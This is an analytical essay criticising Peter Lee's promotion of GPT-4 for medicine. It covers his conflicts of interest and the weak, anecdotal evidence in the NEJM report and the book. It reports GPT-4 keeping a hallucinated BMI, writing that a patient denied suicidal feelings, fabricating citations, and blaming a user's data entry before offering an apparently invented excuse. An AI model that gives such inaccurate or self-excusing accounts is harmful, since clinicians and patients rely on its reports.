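# Criticisms of Peter Lee's advocacy of GPT-4 in medicine, and his conflicts of interest

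## Peter Lee, Microsoft's stake in GPT-4, and the three objections

Peter Lee is an American computer scientist who headed Microsoft Research when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and one of its largest investors. That spring Lee made the case for GPT-4 to doctors in a special report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), written with Sébastien Bubeck and Joseph Petro, and in a book, *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond*, written with the journalist Carey Goldberg and the physician Isaac Kohane. Critics object that Lee had a stake in the product, that he offered examples instead of the trials expected in medicine, and that he understated the risks.

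### Career and early access to the model

Lee took his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1987 with a thesis on compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. He then taught at Carnegie Mellon University, where he became head of the computer science department, and later set up a technology office at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Microsoft (2010) announced in July of that year that it had hired him to run its research laboratory in Redmond. He became head of Microsoft Research in 2013, and for part of the following decade he also ran Microsoft Healthcare, a unit that applied AI and cloud computing to medicine. He is not a physician, but he belongs to the National Academy of Medicine, and his Microsoft biography lists seats on the boards of the Mayo Clinic and the Kaiser Permanente medical school.

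After the book, Lee remained president of Microsoft Research until at least early 2025. He then became President, Microsoft Science, with the job of speeding up scientific and medical discovery through AI. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reported in October that Lee had announced he was leaving Microsoft after 16 years. He expected to advise the Mercedes team on AI, on a one-year contract with an option for a second.

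Lee's involvement with GPT-4 began at the end of the summer of 2022, as he described at a launch event for the book. Harvard's Countway Library holds a transcript of the event. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him about a secret project code-named Davinci-3, the early version of GPT-4. They wanted to understand what it would mean for health care, so the request for an assessment came from the two companies with the most to gain from a favorable one.

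In his 2025 podcast, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, Lee recalled that when Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman first presented the model, he thought their claims couldn't be true. He then grew annoyed with colleagues who were impressed, because he believed they were being fooled, and later worried that Microsoft was "on the verge of making a big bet" on something he doubted. He changed his mind after using the model himself. This counts somewhat against the view that he was just repeating a sales pitch, though it is his own recollection, two years on, in a podcast his employer produced.

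That autumn he looked for medical expertise and called Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School. Kohane had trained in AI in the 1980s, had heard big promises before, and at first wondered what Lee's motive was. Goldberg, who had reported for *The New York Times* and Bloomberg, joined after him. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the three felt they had to finish the book at once, and they worked through the December holidays. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, the NEJM report on March 30, and the book in April. The podcast, in which Lee and his coauthors revisited their predictions, ran from March 20 to August 21, 2025.

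OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, according to the forum post *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*. The podcast was then between its third and fourth episodes. Outside developers could still use GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until October 23, 2026, the date OpenAI had given them in a *Deprecation notice*. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, on January 14, 2027.

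No hospital is deciding today whether to adopt the model that Lee wrote about. People still dispute how someone in his position should make such claims and how doctors should judge them, and both questions come up again with each new model. The model was already changing in 2023. Lee told the launch audience that Davinci-3 had been readier to disagree and argue than the GPT-4 that the public received, and that the change had been "a big problem for us" because he and his coauthors had already written the book. Readers could not have exactly repeated the authors' early conversations with Davinci-3, because that version was never generally released.

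### What Microsoft stood to gain

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, two months before the NEJM report, it announced a further multiyear, multibillion-dollar investment without giving an exact amount. Press reports put it at about $10 billion.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models. Companies can rent them to build on through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which retires models on its own schedule. Patel (2026), a customer who asked on a Microsoft support forum about the coming retirement of GPT-4o, was told that the date for ChatGPT did not apply to Azure. A hospital or medical software firm that adopts an OpenAI model this way is Microsoft's customer. In April 2023, the month the book came out, Microsoft and Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, announced that they would bring GPT-4 into Epic's software to help answer patients' messages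 and analyze records.

The tie closest to medicine is Nuance, a company known for speech recognition software that doctors use for dictation. Microsoft agreed to buy it in April 2021 for $19.7 billion, including debt, and completed the purchase in March 2022, about half a year before Lee first saw Davinci-3. Nuance makes DAX, an AI scribe that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. When the NEJM report appeared, GeekWire wrote that Nuance was already building GPT-4 into a note-taking system and would preview it that summer.

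In the same article, Lee told GeekWire that the use of GPT-4 in medicine he thought about most was relieving doctors and nurses of paperwork. Microsoft had just spent nearly $20 billion in that area and was about to show a product. Lee could have reached the same view without any stake, since doctors have complained about paperwork for years and Microsoft presumably bought Nuance because the complaint is real. But an outsider cannot tell whether the stake influenced him.

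Lee also had a professional stake, because part of his job at Microsoft was to make AI succeed in medicine. The National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*, a short profile from his time at Microsoft Research, describes him as overseeing teams that turned research into new lines of business, the largest of which was the company's health care and life sciences effort. It is harder to say how much money depended on that success, because medicine is one of many markets for both GPT-4 and Azure.

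Microsoft's interest in medicine also continued after GPT-4. Herrera notes that in 2025 the company presented a diagnostic tool and claimed that it was four times as accurate as the doctors it was compared with, and far cheaper.

### The objections, and the standards behind them

The first objection is that Lee was promoting a product from which his employer stood to profit, so readers had reason to discount his judgment of it. The second is that he supported large claims mainly with selected conversations that he and his coauthors had with GPT-4, which cannot show that the model helps patients. The third is that he named the dangers but gave them too little weight relative to the potential benefits.

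Few critics direct these objections at Lee by name. Much of the relevant material is either research that tests the kind of claim he made but doesn't mention him, or general criticism of the AI industry that also applies to him. Neither should count as an attack on Lee, but both can help readers judge whether the objections are sound.

A conflict of interest is a financial or professional stake that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. Lee had one by that definition, but this does not mean he was dishonest. Medicine takes such stakes seriously because drug companies have long paid for many of the studies of their own products. Systematic reviews of drug and device research have found that company-funded studies favor the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. This can happen without fraud, through the choice of what to compare the product with, which results to emphasize,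 and which studies to publish.

Journals therefore ask authors to publicly disclose any stake that might matter. Disclosure informs readers, but it doesn't remove the stake or help them judge how much, if at all, to discount what they read. Lee's job at Microsoft was already public knowledge. The objection from interest has force only if it holds that disclosure was not enough, and that claims this large called for evidence from people without a stake.

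An anecdote here means a report of a single case that someone noticed and chose to pass on. Goldberg told a typical one at the launch event. A nurse had suffered severe hand pain for about eight weeks, and her doctor had sent her to an orthopedic specialist and a rheumatologist. In frustration, she typed her own clinical data into a chatbot (ChatGPT or GPT-4, Goldberg thought). Its answer gave possible causes, including a list of medications, one of which she was taking. She stopped taking it, and the pain went away.

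If the story is accurate, it shows that a chatbot can point to a likely cause that several clinicians have missed, but not how often this happens. We could hear the same story whether chatbots helped one such patient in five or one in five thousand, and even if, for each patient they helped, two others stopped taking a drug they needed. Talks seldom mention patients harmed in this way. The story also has smaller weaknesses. The pain might have faded by itself after eight weeks. The patient was a nurse, who knew which data to enter and how to interpret the reply. Goldberg heard the story from a physician, not from the patient.

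Researchers can address some of the weaknesses of anecdotes without a full trial. They can give a model a fixed set of cases with known answers and count how many it gets right, which gives an accuracy rate that a single anecdote can't. But accuracy on written cases doesn't show what happens when a busy doctor or a worried patient acts on the model's answer.

Medical researchers use randomized trials for that, assigning people to a treatment or tool by chance. To test the lesson of the hand-pain story, they might recruit several hundred patients with unexplained pain and give a randomly chosen half a chatbot along with their usual care. Months later, they would count how many in each group had the right diagnosis, how many still had pain, and how many had been harmed. Because patients were assigned by chance, the two groups should otherwise be alike, including in how ill and how persistent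 the patients were. If the outcomes differ by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely reason.

Doctors learned this from certain drugs they gave in the 1980s to patients who had survived heart attacks. They gave them because the drugs calmed the irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. The reasoning was good, and doctors could see the effect on the monitor. When researchers finally ran a randomized trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

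The second objection also strengthens the first. Anyone who collects examples has to choose among them, and a stake can affect the choice without the collector noticing. A well-run trial leaves less room for this bias because the researchers choose what to compare and which outcome to measure before they know the results.

Still, trials take years, which weakens the demand for them in this case. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT about two years after its release, so a careful trial might have reported on a model that most people could no longer use. Patients were also already using ChatGPT, and Kohane told the launch audience that seeing this convinced him the disruption would come whether or not the medical establishment took part. One can accept all this and still think that advocates should claim less when evidence is missing.

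### Lee's position

In the abstract of a talk at the University of Washington, Lee described systems like GPT-4 as possibly "the most significant technological advance in health care and medicine to date". He expected GPT-4 to cut paperwork, help doctors list possible diagnoses, as a colleague might, and convert medical records between incompatible formats. He also thought it could make care more empathetic by suggesting words of comfort for patients. He regarded it as an early step, and according to GeekWire he told his audience at the university that "GPT-4 is not the disruption" but that the models after it would be.

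He was also open about hallucination, the tendency of a model to present false statements as fact. At that lecture he showed how small an error can be, using a doctor's note in which GPT-4 had rounded a number down where the convention is to round up. The NEJM report called the combination of such errors and a confident tone "dangerous". Later in 2023, Lee told a conference of health care professionals that AI carried serious risks to patients' health as well as great potential, as Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023) reported. He also admitted that neither he nor anyone else could explain how GPT-4 came by its abilities. Because Lee spoke publicly about the risks, the third objection has to be about whether he gave them enough weight.

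Lee consistently wanted the medical community to "take ownership of the question of whether, when and how" to use the technology, which left it free to refuse. He also anticipated the first objection, and worried that readers would take the book for a sales pitch. He answered that doctors could not decide about something they did not understand, and that they needed to catch up fast. That is reasonable, but while GPT-4 was secret, only people to whom OpenAI and Microsoft had given access could write the briefing, so doctors who were supposed to decide for themselves began with an account from one of the sellers.

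## The 2023 journal article and the quality of its evidence

*Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023) is a seven-page introduction to GPT-4 for doctors. NEJM published it as a special report in the issue that opened its series on AI in medicine, which Kohane helped edit as a guest. Lee, Bubeck and Petro, who admitted their bias as employees of the companies behind GPT-4, offered the article as a contribution to public discussion. It is not a clinical study. They wrote that "medicine is taught by example" and so gave three: a clinical note, a question from the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and a curbside consult, in which one doctor informally asks another about a patient.

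Lee and colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 gets more than 90% of USMLE questions right, that it "generally provides useful responses" to curbside consults, and that its replies to questions with a firm answer are "almost always correct". The article has no account of how any of this was measured. The supplementary appendix doesn't seem to have one either, since they described it as transcripts of further conversations and mentioned no scored test. Microsoft Research and OpenAI had by then been studying GPT-4's medical uses for six months. Lee and colleagues called what they published "a small fraction of our experiments" and didn't explain how they had chosen it.

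### The clinical note

For the first example, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the transcript of a medical visit and asked it to write the doctor's note. They had also experimented with recordings from Nuance's DAX, but to protect patients' privacy they published a transcript from a public dataset. The patient, Meg, is a 20-year-old college runner who is 5'5" and has an eating disorder. The doctor weighs Meg with her back to the scale and doesn't say her weight.

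GPT-4's note put Meg's body-mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) at 14.8. Calculating a BMI requires a weight, and the authors rightly labeled the figure a hallucination. They then opened a second session, gave GPT-4 the transcript and the note, and asked it to list any facts in the note that weren't explicit in the transcript. Its reply listed the BMI first, and the authors reported that GPT-4 had spotted its own hallucination.

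The printed reply is less impressive than that. It describes the BMI as "calculated from her weight and height, but not revealed to her", and recommends a remark that the figure rests on the clinician's measurement or estimate. So GPT-4 flagged the number as unspoken but treated it as real. The user then supplied a weight of 87 pounds and asked for a revision. The revised note lists that weight and the height, "resulting in a BMI of 14.8". In pounds and inches, BMI is weight times 703, divided by the square of height:

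87 × 703 ÷ 65² = 61,161 ÷ 4,225 ≈ 14.5

At that height, a BMI of 14.8 corresponds to a weight of about 89 pounds. GPT-4 had kept its invented number and added a calculation that gives a different result. This check doesn't come from a published critic, but anyone can repeat it, and the comparison of note and transcript that follows, from the figures in the article.

The error wouldn't have changed Meg's treatment, since both figures fall in psychiatrists' most severe band for anorexia in adults. But the correction made the note more misleading. A colleague reading the first version might have wondered where 14.8 came from, but the second version lists a weight and a height beside it, so a reader has little reason to question the number.

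Other errors in the note are more serious. When the doctor asks Meg whether she feels suicidal, she replies that she is busy and tired of everyone nagging her. GPT-4 wrote that she "denies feeling suicidal". It also wrote that the doctor had discussed possible hospitalization with Meg and her mother, although the transcript ends with the doctor proposing to bring the mother in. GPT-4 flagged neither statement in the second session, and both are still in the revised note. The revision also introduced an error, that the blood test would assess "her anemia", a condition nobody in the transcript mentions. The false denial is the most worrying error because another doctor could read it and conclude that Meg had said she was not suicidal.

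The review did improve the note in one way, by fixing some vagueness. The revised version names the signs behind the diagnosis, including downy hair, an irregular heartbeat and a low pulse, all of which were already in the transcript.

Lee and colleagues used this example to support the broader claim that GPT-4 "can be very good at catching such mistakes", both its own and those of humans. In their other example, GPT-4 had claimed to hold a master's degree in public health during a conversation about the diabetes drug metformin, and in a new session it pointed out that chatbots don't have degrees. That mistake was easier to catch than the BMI error because it required only general knowledge, while the BMI error required GPT-4 to notice that a fact was missing and later do some arithmetic.

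One failure doesn't show how often such checks fail. Still, Lee and his coauthors chose this example to show the method working, and they treated GPT-4's reply as a success when it was at best a partial one. A tired doctor approving notes at the end of the day would probably do the same. They left open how far GPT-4 could help with fact checking, and recommended that future products include this "and other mechanisms" for handling errors. A calculator and a rule requiring a recorded weight would have been enough for the BMI.

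All three examples date from December 2022, when Lee and his coauthors had a prerelease version of GPT-4. They reran them on the model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and reported better responses, without the invented degree or the invented BMI. This is only mildly encouraging, because GPT-4 could answer the same prompt differently each time, so one rerun without these errors may be luck. They also warned that GPT-4's behavior might improve or degrade as OpenAI changed it.

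### The exam score

The second example is a standard multiple-choice question about a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine a week after a sore throat. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection, chose the right laboratory test, and explained why the other options were wrong.

Lee and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 scored more than 90% on the exam, but they didn't say which questions they had used, how many there were, or how they had worded the prompts. The only reference they gave for the score is a book chapter about the exam itself.

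Other researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI had documented a test of GPT-4 in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), first posted ten days before the NEJM report. They bought official practice materials from the body that administers the exam: a self-assessment with 2,173 questions and a sample exam with 376. They asked GPT-4 each question twice, once with five solved questions in the prompt and once with none. The exam has three parts, called steps, which doctors take at different stages of training.

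| Percentage correct | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, five solved questions | 85.2 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| Self-assessment, none | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Sample exam, five solved questions | 85.7 | 83.3 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
| Sample exam, none | 80.7 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 84.3 |

GPT-4 exceeded 90% on one part of one test, but Lee's figure could still be an honest report of a different test. Nori and colleagues found that the base model, before OpenAI's training for safety and instruction-following, scored about three to five points higher, and Lee's team had worked with a prerelease version. The team may also have left out questions that refer to images, which GPT-4 answered less well. Readers of the NEJM report had no way to know whether either factor affected the figure. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers reported in *Can Generalist Foundation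 Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed 90% on MedQA, an unofficial set of USMLE-style questions. This required combining several prompting techniques.

A few points make little practical difference on an exam that candidates pass with about 60%. Whether the score reflects an ability to practice medicine is a bigger problem. About one question in seven on the documented test, a self-assessment, referred to a photograph, chart or other image that the researchers never showed GPT-4. It still got about 70% of those right. Nori and colleagues attributed this to logical reasoning and test-taking strategies, but test-taking strategies are not much use with a patient, because there is no list of possible answers to choose from. They also noted that they had left out the exam's interactive case simulations and that their scores might not match GPT-4's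 performance on a live exam.

They looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorized the questions and found none in the official materials. Because OpenAI hadn't published the training data, they could only probe the model for traces of it. Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024), in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, made a related criticism of OpenAI's own report on the model, not of Lee's article. They objected to the restricted access to training data and the lack of uncertainty estimates, which they considered crucial in health care.

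Nori and colleagues had much the same stake in GPT-4 as Lee, yet they published their method, a lower score and a list of limitations. The stake alone therefore doesn't explain why the NEJM report lacks these things. Limited space might explain it, or the type of article, since readers wouldn't expect a methods section in a special report for a general audience. A sentence citing the other paper would have taken up very little space, though the article may have been too far along to add one by the time that paper appeared.

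Researchers have since moved away from exam scores. A 2026 abstract listed by Stanford Health Care introduces MedHELM, a set of tests built around tasks that doctors do. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Matthew Lungren and their coauthors wrote that near-perfect exam results do not adequately reflect real practice. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, compared judging a model by exams alone to judging a driver by the written test. It also cited a review in the medical journal *JAMA* which found that only 5% of evaluations used real patient data.

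### The curbside consult and the Stanford test

In the third example, a clinician asked how to tell whether a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was having a flare-up. GPT-4 listed the signs and included a caution that heart failure or a clot in the lung can look similar. When told that the patient was tired and turning blue, it identified a possible emergency and recommended oxygen, drugs to open the airways, and a call to a specialist.

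Most of this is sound textbook advice, but GPT-4 set a target for blood oxygen of "at least 90%" with no upper limit. Guidelines for these patients usually recommend 88 to 92 percent, because too much oxygen can make some of them retain carbon dioxide. A lung specialist would add the upper limit from habit but wouldn't have needed to ask GPT-4. Lee and colleagues printed the exchange without comment to illustrate their claim that GPT-4's responses are generally useful.

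Few published responses address the article by name. NEJM printed two letters about it on June 22, 2023, one from Kataoka and So (2023) and one from Fernandes and Souto (2023). A more detailed response, Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023), had appeared on March 31, the day after the article. In it, Horvitz and Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor, called Lee's examples promising but noted that they "do not offer a quantitative evaluation", then gave early results from their own test.

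Their group took 64 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to an in-house consultation service. Doctors used the service when good published evidence was lacking, and it answered by analyzing the records of similar patients. One doctor had asked whether patients on ibuprofen reach different peak blood sugar levels from patients on acetaminophen. Twelve physicians compared GPT-4's answers with the service's earlier reports. They judged whether each answer was wrong enough to harm a patient, and whether it was similar to the report and would lead them to the same action.

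On the second question, the physicians said in 41% of their judgments that GPT-4 agreed with the known answer, and in about 30% that it disagreed. They couldn't tell in the other 29%. They rated 93% of the responses safe. The agreement rate for GPT-3.5, the previous model, was 21%.

The group also found that GPT-4's answers varied when they repeated a question on different days. On a measure of shared vocabulary, where 1 means two texts use exactly the same words, repeated answers averaged 0.29. This probably overstates the inconsistency, since two answers can give the same advice in different words. In the pair the group published, GPT-4 first wrote that the two painkillers don't differ significantly in their effect on blood sugar, then that the evidence is limited and any effects are generally too small to matter.

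Michael Millenson (2023) brought the Stanford test to a wider audience in *Forbes* on April 16. He contrasted the 41% with the NEJM report's statement that GPT-4 "generally provides useful responses", which he noted came without specifics. He concluded that if the Stanford data held up, passing an exam doesn't necessarily make a good doctor. His contrast is fair as a complaint about missing numbers, but he overstated what the 41% measured by describing it as agreement with "the correct clinical answer".

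*Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (Dash, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) reported on 66 questions and counted a result only when more than six of the twelve physicians gave the same verdict. By that rule, GPT-4 agreed with the known answer on 13 questions and disagreed on 15. The majority couldn't assess its answer on 3, and there was no majority on the other 35. Agreement was therefore about 20%, half the figure in *Forbes*. Most of the drop comes from the counting method, because the blog post had tallied the physicians' individual verdicts.

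The graders hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.14 on whether answers matched the report and 0.09 on harm. On 61 of the 66 questions, at least one physician thought GPT-4's answer agreed with the report, and on 64 at least one thought it disagreed, so at least 59 questions drew both opinions. The majority did not judge any GPT-4 answer harmful, but at least one physician found potential harm in 22. Some physicians counted made-up references as harmful. GPT-4 cited references in 14 answers, and 9 of those included fabricated ones.

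The "known answer" was also an imperfect standard. It came from one hospital's records, which GPT-4 had never seen, and some of the analyses involved few patients. Dash and colleagues cautioned that an answer that disagrees with such a report can still be useful, and that agreement may be falsely reassuring. They concluded that GPT-4's answers were largely safe and credible but often missed what the doctor needed to know. Dev Dash, the lead author, sounded less impressed in the New York Times' *How chatbots are helping doctors be more human and empathetic* (2023), describing its replies as occasionally wrong and more often unhelpful or inconsistent.

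These questions were also harder than the COPD example, so the test doesn't refute Lee's claim about ordinary curbside consults. But it suggests that whether GPT-4's answers are "generally useful" depends a great deal on the question, who asks it, and who judges the answer.

The testers also had conflicting interests. Shah and Saurabh Gombar had co-founded Atropos Health, which sells a service very similar to the one that had supplied the answer key. A poor result for GPT-4 would suit Atropos, which later republished an excerpt from Millenson's article on its website. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Atropos compares how well leading LLMs generate clinical evidence*, the company also later ran its own comparison, which included its own rival product, and found general-purpose chatbots unfit for clinical decisions.

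Horvitz and Lungren, however, worked for Microsoft. Horvitz helped conceive the study, and both men had early access to GPT-4 and put the questions to it. The paper also has a favorable passage on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which gave no fabricated references on the nine questions where GPT-4 had done so. All twelve graders, including Shah, Gombar and Lungren, had co-written the paper and knew which answers came from GPT-4. The paper's unfavorable results therefore did not come from a test independent of Microsoft. A post co-written by one of Lee's Microsoft colleagues also contained one of the clearest statements that Lee's article lacked numbers.

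The test was also quick. Horvitz and Lungren submitted the questions on March 22, 2023, and the first results were online nine days later. Stanford already had the questions and the reports to compare against, which saved a lot of work. But Lee's team had six months, which was too short for a randomized trial but long enough to have doctors grade answers to a few dozen consult questions and to report the results as a rate.

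## The 2023 book and its independence from Microsoft

*The AI Revolution in Medicine*, by Lee, Goldberg and colleagues, came out about two weeks after the NEJM report. It runs to some 280 pages but does not supply the methods that the article lacked. It repeats the exam score of more than 90%, again without saying which questions were used, and reuses the article's exam question and its conversation about metformin. Much of the rest consists of conversations with GPT-4 and comments on them. Lee wrote that the purpose was "to tell you stories about our observations", and an introductory note says that the authors often shortened GPT-4's replies but never altered them. Readers had to trust the authors to choose and shorten the examples fairly, so their ties to the companies matter more than they would in a study with a published method.

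### Ties to Microsoft and OpenAI

Lee was open about his position on the first page of chapter 1, where he gives his Microsoft title and describes his work on the model as an "assignment from both companies". In the foreword, Sam Altman says that he and Kevin Scott decided to give a small number of people early access. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, endorsed the book on its cover, where the publisher also advertised the authors as "three insiders".

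| Person | Part in the article or book | Position in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lee | First author of both | Head of Microsoft Research |
| Sébastien Bubeck | Coauthor of the article, contributor to the book | Researcher at Microsoft |
| Joseph Petro | Coauthor of the article | Employee of Nuance, which Microsoft owns |
| Isaac Kohane | Coauthor of the book, guest editor of the NEJM series | Department chair at Harvard Medical School |
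| Carey Goldberg | Coauthor of the book | Journalist, formerly at Bloomberg |
| Sam Altman | Wrote the book's foreword | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Kevin Scott | Interviewed for the book | Chief technology officer of Microsoft |

Kohane's roles overlapped the most awkwardly. NEJM named him as guest editor directly above Lee's article. Two weeks earlier, on March 16, the two men had finished their book, according to Philip Greenspun's *New book on ChatGPT in medicine* (2023), a blog review by a friend of two of the book's authors. The printed article doesn't mention the book. It lists the authors' employers, thanks Altman for supporting the early access, and refers readers to disclosure forms on NEJM's website.

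A guest editor doesn't necessarily handle every article in a series, and journals usually keep editors away from manuscripts by close collaborators, so the overlap isn't evidence that Kohane helped get the article published. He was an obvious choice for guest editor, having worked on medical AI for decades. But a doctor reading the page could easily have taken him for an outsider to Lee's project. By the time of the launch event, Kohane was also editor in chief of *NEJM AI*, a new journal from the same publisher.

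Some of the people the authors interviewed about GPT-4's benefits also worked for Microsoft. David Shaywitz (2023), in *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man*, quotes Scott and a Microsoft AI specialist, Karmel Allison, on how useful the technology will be. Greenspun quotes Jim Weinstein, a health equity expert at Microsoft, who thought GPT-4 could cut unnecessary costs.

### What the authors' replies settle

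Lee and colleagues put the NEJM report's admission of bias in its closing paragraph, pages after the claims that most needed it, such as the exam score. In the same sentence, they predicted that doctors and patients, who had already started using chatbots, would use them more and more.

The authors' note in the book states more firmly that neither Harvard Medical School, Microsoft nor OpenAI "had any editorial control". Goldberg repeated this at the launch event, and Lee added that it was "really very obvious", according to Countway Library's transcript. The text supports this claim to some extent, because it includes failures that a marketing department would have cut. In one example, Kohane gave GPT-4 ten days of a patient's salt intake and blood pressure and asked how closely the two were correlated. It answered 0.88, but the correct figure is 0.97. When Kohane pointed this out, GPT-4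 suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly. It accepted the correction only after he pasted in his own calculation, and then attributed its error to a term it had not squared. Lee suspected that it had made up this explanation.

The authors were probably free to write what they believed. But Microsoft had little need to edit a book whose first author ran its research division, and Lee's job there could have influenced what he wrote even if no one interfered.

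Editorial freedom also did not widen access to the model before its release. Goldberg said at Harvard that for a time Lee and Kohane had access and she, their co-author, did not.

Kohane told the same audience that he and his co-authors did not know which medical sources OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and he expected doctors to object to this eventually. The NEJM report, however, states that GPT-4 and two other models "have been trained entirely on data obtained from open sources on the Internet". OpenAI's own technical report, published two weeks earlier, also mentions data licensed from other companies. The NEJM statement looks like an ordinary mistake, and it did not obviously help Microsoft. But it shows that someone could work with the model for six months, and work for OpenAI's partner, without knowing what data it was trained on.

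Lee's other defense was that Microsoft's public relations staff "hated" the project because, he said, they disliked how it looked for two elite institutions, Microsoft and Harvard, to work together. This makes it unlikely that the book began as a marketing campaign. But the staff were worried about appearances, and the company's leadership had asked for the underlying work and later gave Lee a podcast about it.

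Lee gave two reasons for bringing in Goldberg, a journalist. He worried that the book would look like a sales pitch, and neither he nor Kohane trusted his own writing. In 2025 Lee mentioned only the second reason, recalling that they would have written in a "hopelessly academic style". He said Kohane had suggested Goldberg, whom he had known for about 25 years. She cut whole pages of the two men's drafts and advised them to "dare to be sexy". She also spoke for patients, which neither of the other authors did. This was valuable work, but she did it as a coauthor, whereas a reporter covering Microsoft from outside would have looked for people who disagreed with Lee.

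In Lee's 2025 account, a colleague who ran a clinic wrote to him a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT to say that the receptionist was already using it to write notes to patients after their visits. Lee and Kohane knew about hallucinations, and thought someone should explain what the technology could and couldn't do. Lee wasn't sure of the timing, and in 2023 he had said the idea for the book came before ChatGPT. Either way, the email counts in the authors' favor, because it suggests that people needed a guide.

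The authors also appealed to their reputations. Lee wrote that people who know him "will tell you I'm no hype-monger". Goldberg defended the excitement in an April 2023 opinion article, *This time, the hype about AI in medicine is warranted*. On the podcast she explained that Kohane had always been the person who debunked scientific hype for her, so when he called at seven one morning, beside himself after trying the model, she knew it was serious. A skeptic's change of mind deserves some weight, but this one is much weaker evidence of what GPT-4 would do for patients than of how impressive it was in conversation, which nobody disputes. Lee's description of himself also seems inconsistent with another passage in the same chapter, where he compares being without GPT-4 to leaving home without a phone and hopes to share "this feeling of necessity" with readers. He was arguing that people would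 use GPT-4 widely and so needed to understand its dangers, but an advertiser would want readers to have the same feeling.

On the podcast in 2025, Lee said he had argued inside Microsoft against the company selling its own AI scribe, because he preferred to let other firms build theirs on its cloud. He evidently lost the argument, since Microsoft sells one, DAX. If he remembered correctly, he was willing to oppose his employer on the product closest to the book's main theme, paperwork. But those firms would have paid Microsoft for computing, so he was recommending a different way for it to profit from the same market.

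### The fictional prologue

The book opens with a story about Kristen Chan, a hospital resident. The authors call it "pure fiction" but add that everything in it is "well within the documented current capabilities" of GPT-4, and they repeat the claim when the story ends. One of Chan's patients, a young man with cystic fibrosis, suddenly goes into shock. She whispers a question into her phone. GPT-4 answers that his experimental antibiotic lowered white blood cell counts in 5% of patients in a recently published study, and that his own count has fallen over his last three blood tests. It adds that G-CSF, a drug that stimulates white cell production, reversed the problem in the study. Later, GPT-4 finds a clinical trial for a cancer patient, sends an insurance request to Chan's inbox, and looks at Chan's own health data.

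The GPT-4 that OpenAI released that month could not do this by itself. Its knowledge ended in September 2021, according to one of its replies printed a few pages later, so it wouldn't have known about a recent study. It also had no connection to hospital records. Software would have had to fetch the chart and the paper and put the relevant parts into the prompt. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, and the chart of a patient with cystic fibrosis is often far longer.

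The prologue has a fair defense. If a doctor had pasted in the blood results and the paper, GPT-4 could probably have connected them and drafted the insurance letter, and Lee mentions in chapter 1 that Microsoft had already combined GPT-4 with its Bing search engine. On this reading, the authors were describing the model's skill with language and assumed that engineers would supply the connections. They also admitted that no hospital had yet adopted it widely. But "documented current capabilities" suggests that someone had seen the whole scene work. The scene with the antibiotic depends on something like retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of looking up documents and supplying them to a model along with the question. Researchers at Facebook had described the technique in 2020, but Lee said in 2025 that he had not conceived of it.

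The story's medicine is also questionable. Guidelines for septic shock call for effective antibiotics within an hour, while G-CSF usually needs a day or more to raise white cell counts. Chan gives G-CSF first, and decides to change the patient's antibiotic, for which she requests the insurer's approval, only after he has left for intensive care. Her cancer patient has myeloma, a blood cancer, but GPT-4 suggests a trial and supports it with results from patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. This mismatch, which appears in the publisher's sample chapters, is probably the authors' mistake, but neither Chan nor an experienced cancer nurse notices it in the story. No published critic seems to have made these points, and an invented scene need not meet the standard of a textbook. Still, the authors presented it as an example of safe use, with a doctor who checks the answers.

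In his foreword, Altman lists four things that GPT-4 can do in medicine, but the four sources he cites for them are all older than GPT-4's release. One is a 2021 paper about GPT-3, and another is a magazine explainer from June 2022, months before Lee first saw GPT-4.

### Trials and regulation

Kohane addressed the demand for trials in chapter 4, "Trust but Verify". As Greenspun summarizes it, Kohane argued that a clinical trial normally tests one narrow use, whereas GPT-4 can attempt almost anything a doctor might ask. Regulators couldn't run a trial to approve an individual doctor, and for the same reason they probably can't run one to approve a general model. Kohane concluded that such models should work as partners to doctors and not replace them. He also considered treating the model as a trainee, as medicine approves young doctors by examining them and then supervising them for years.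 He discussed this comparison in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*.

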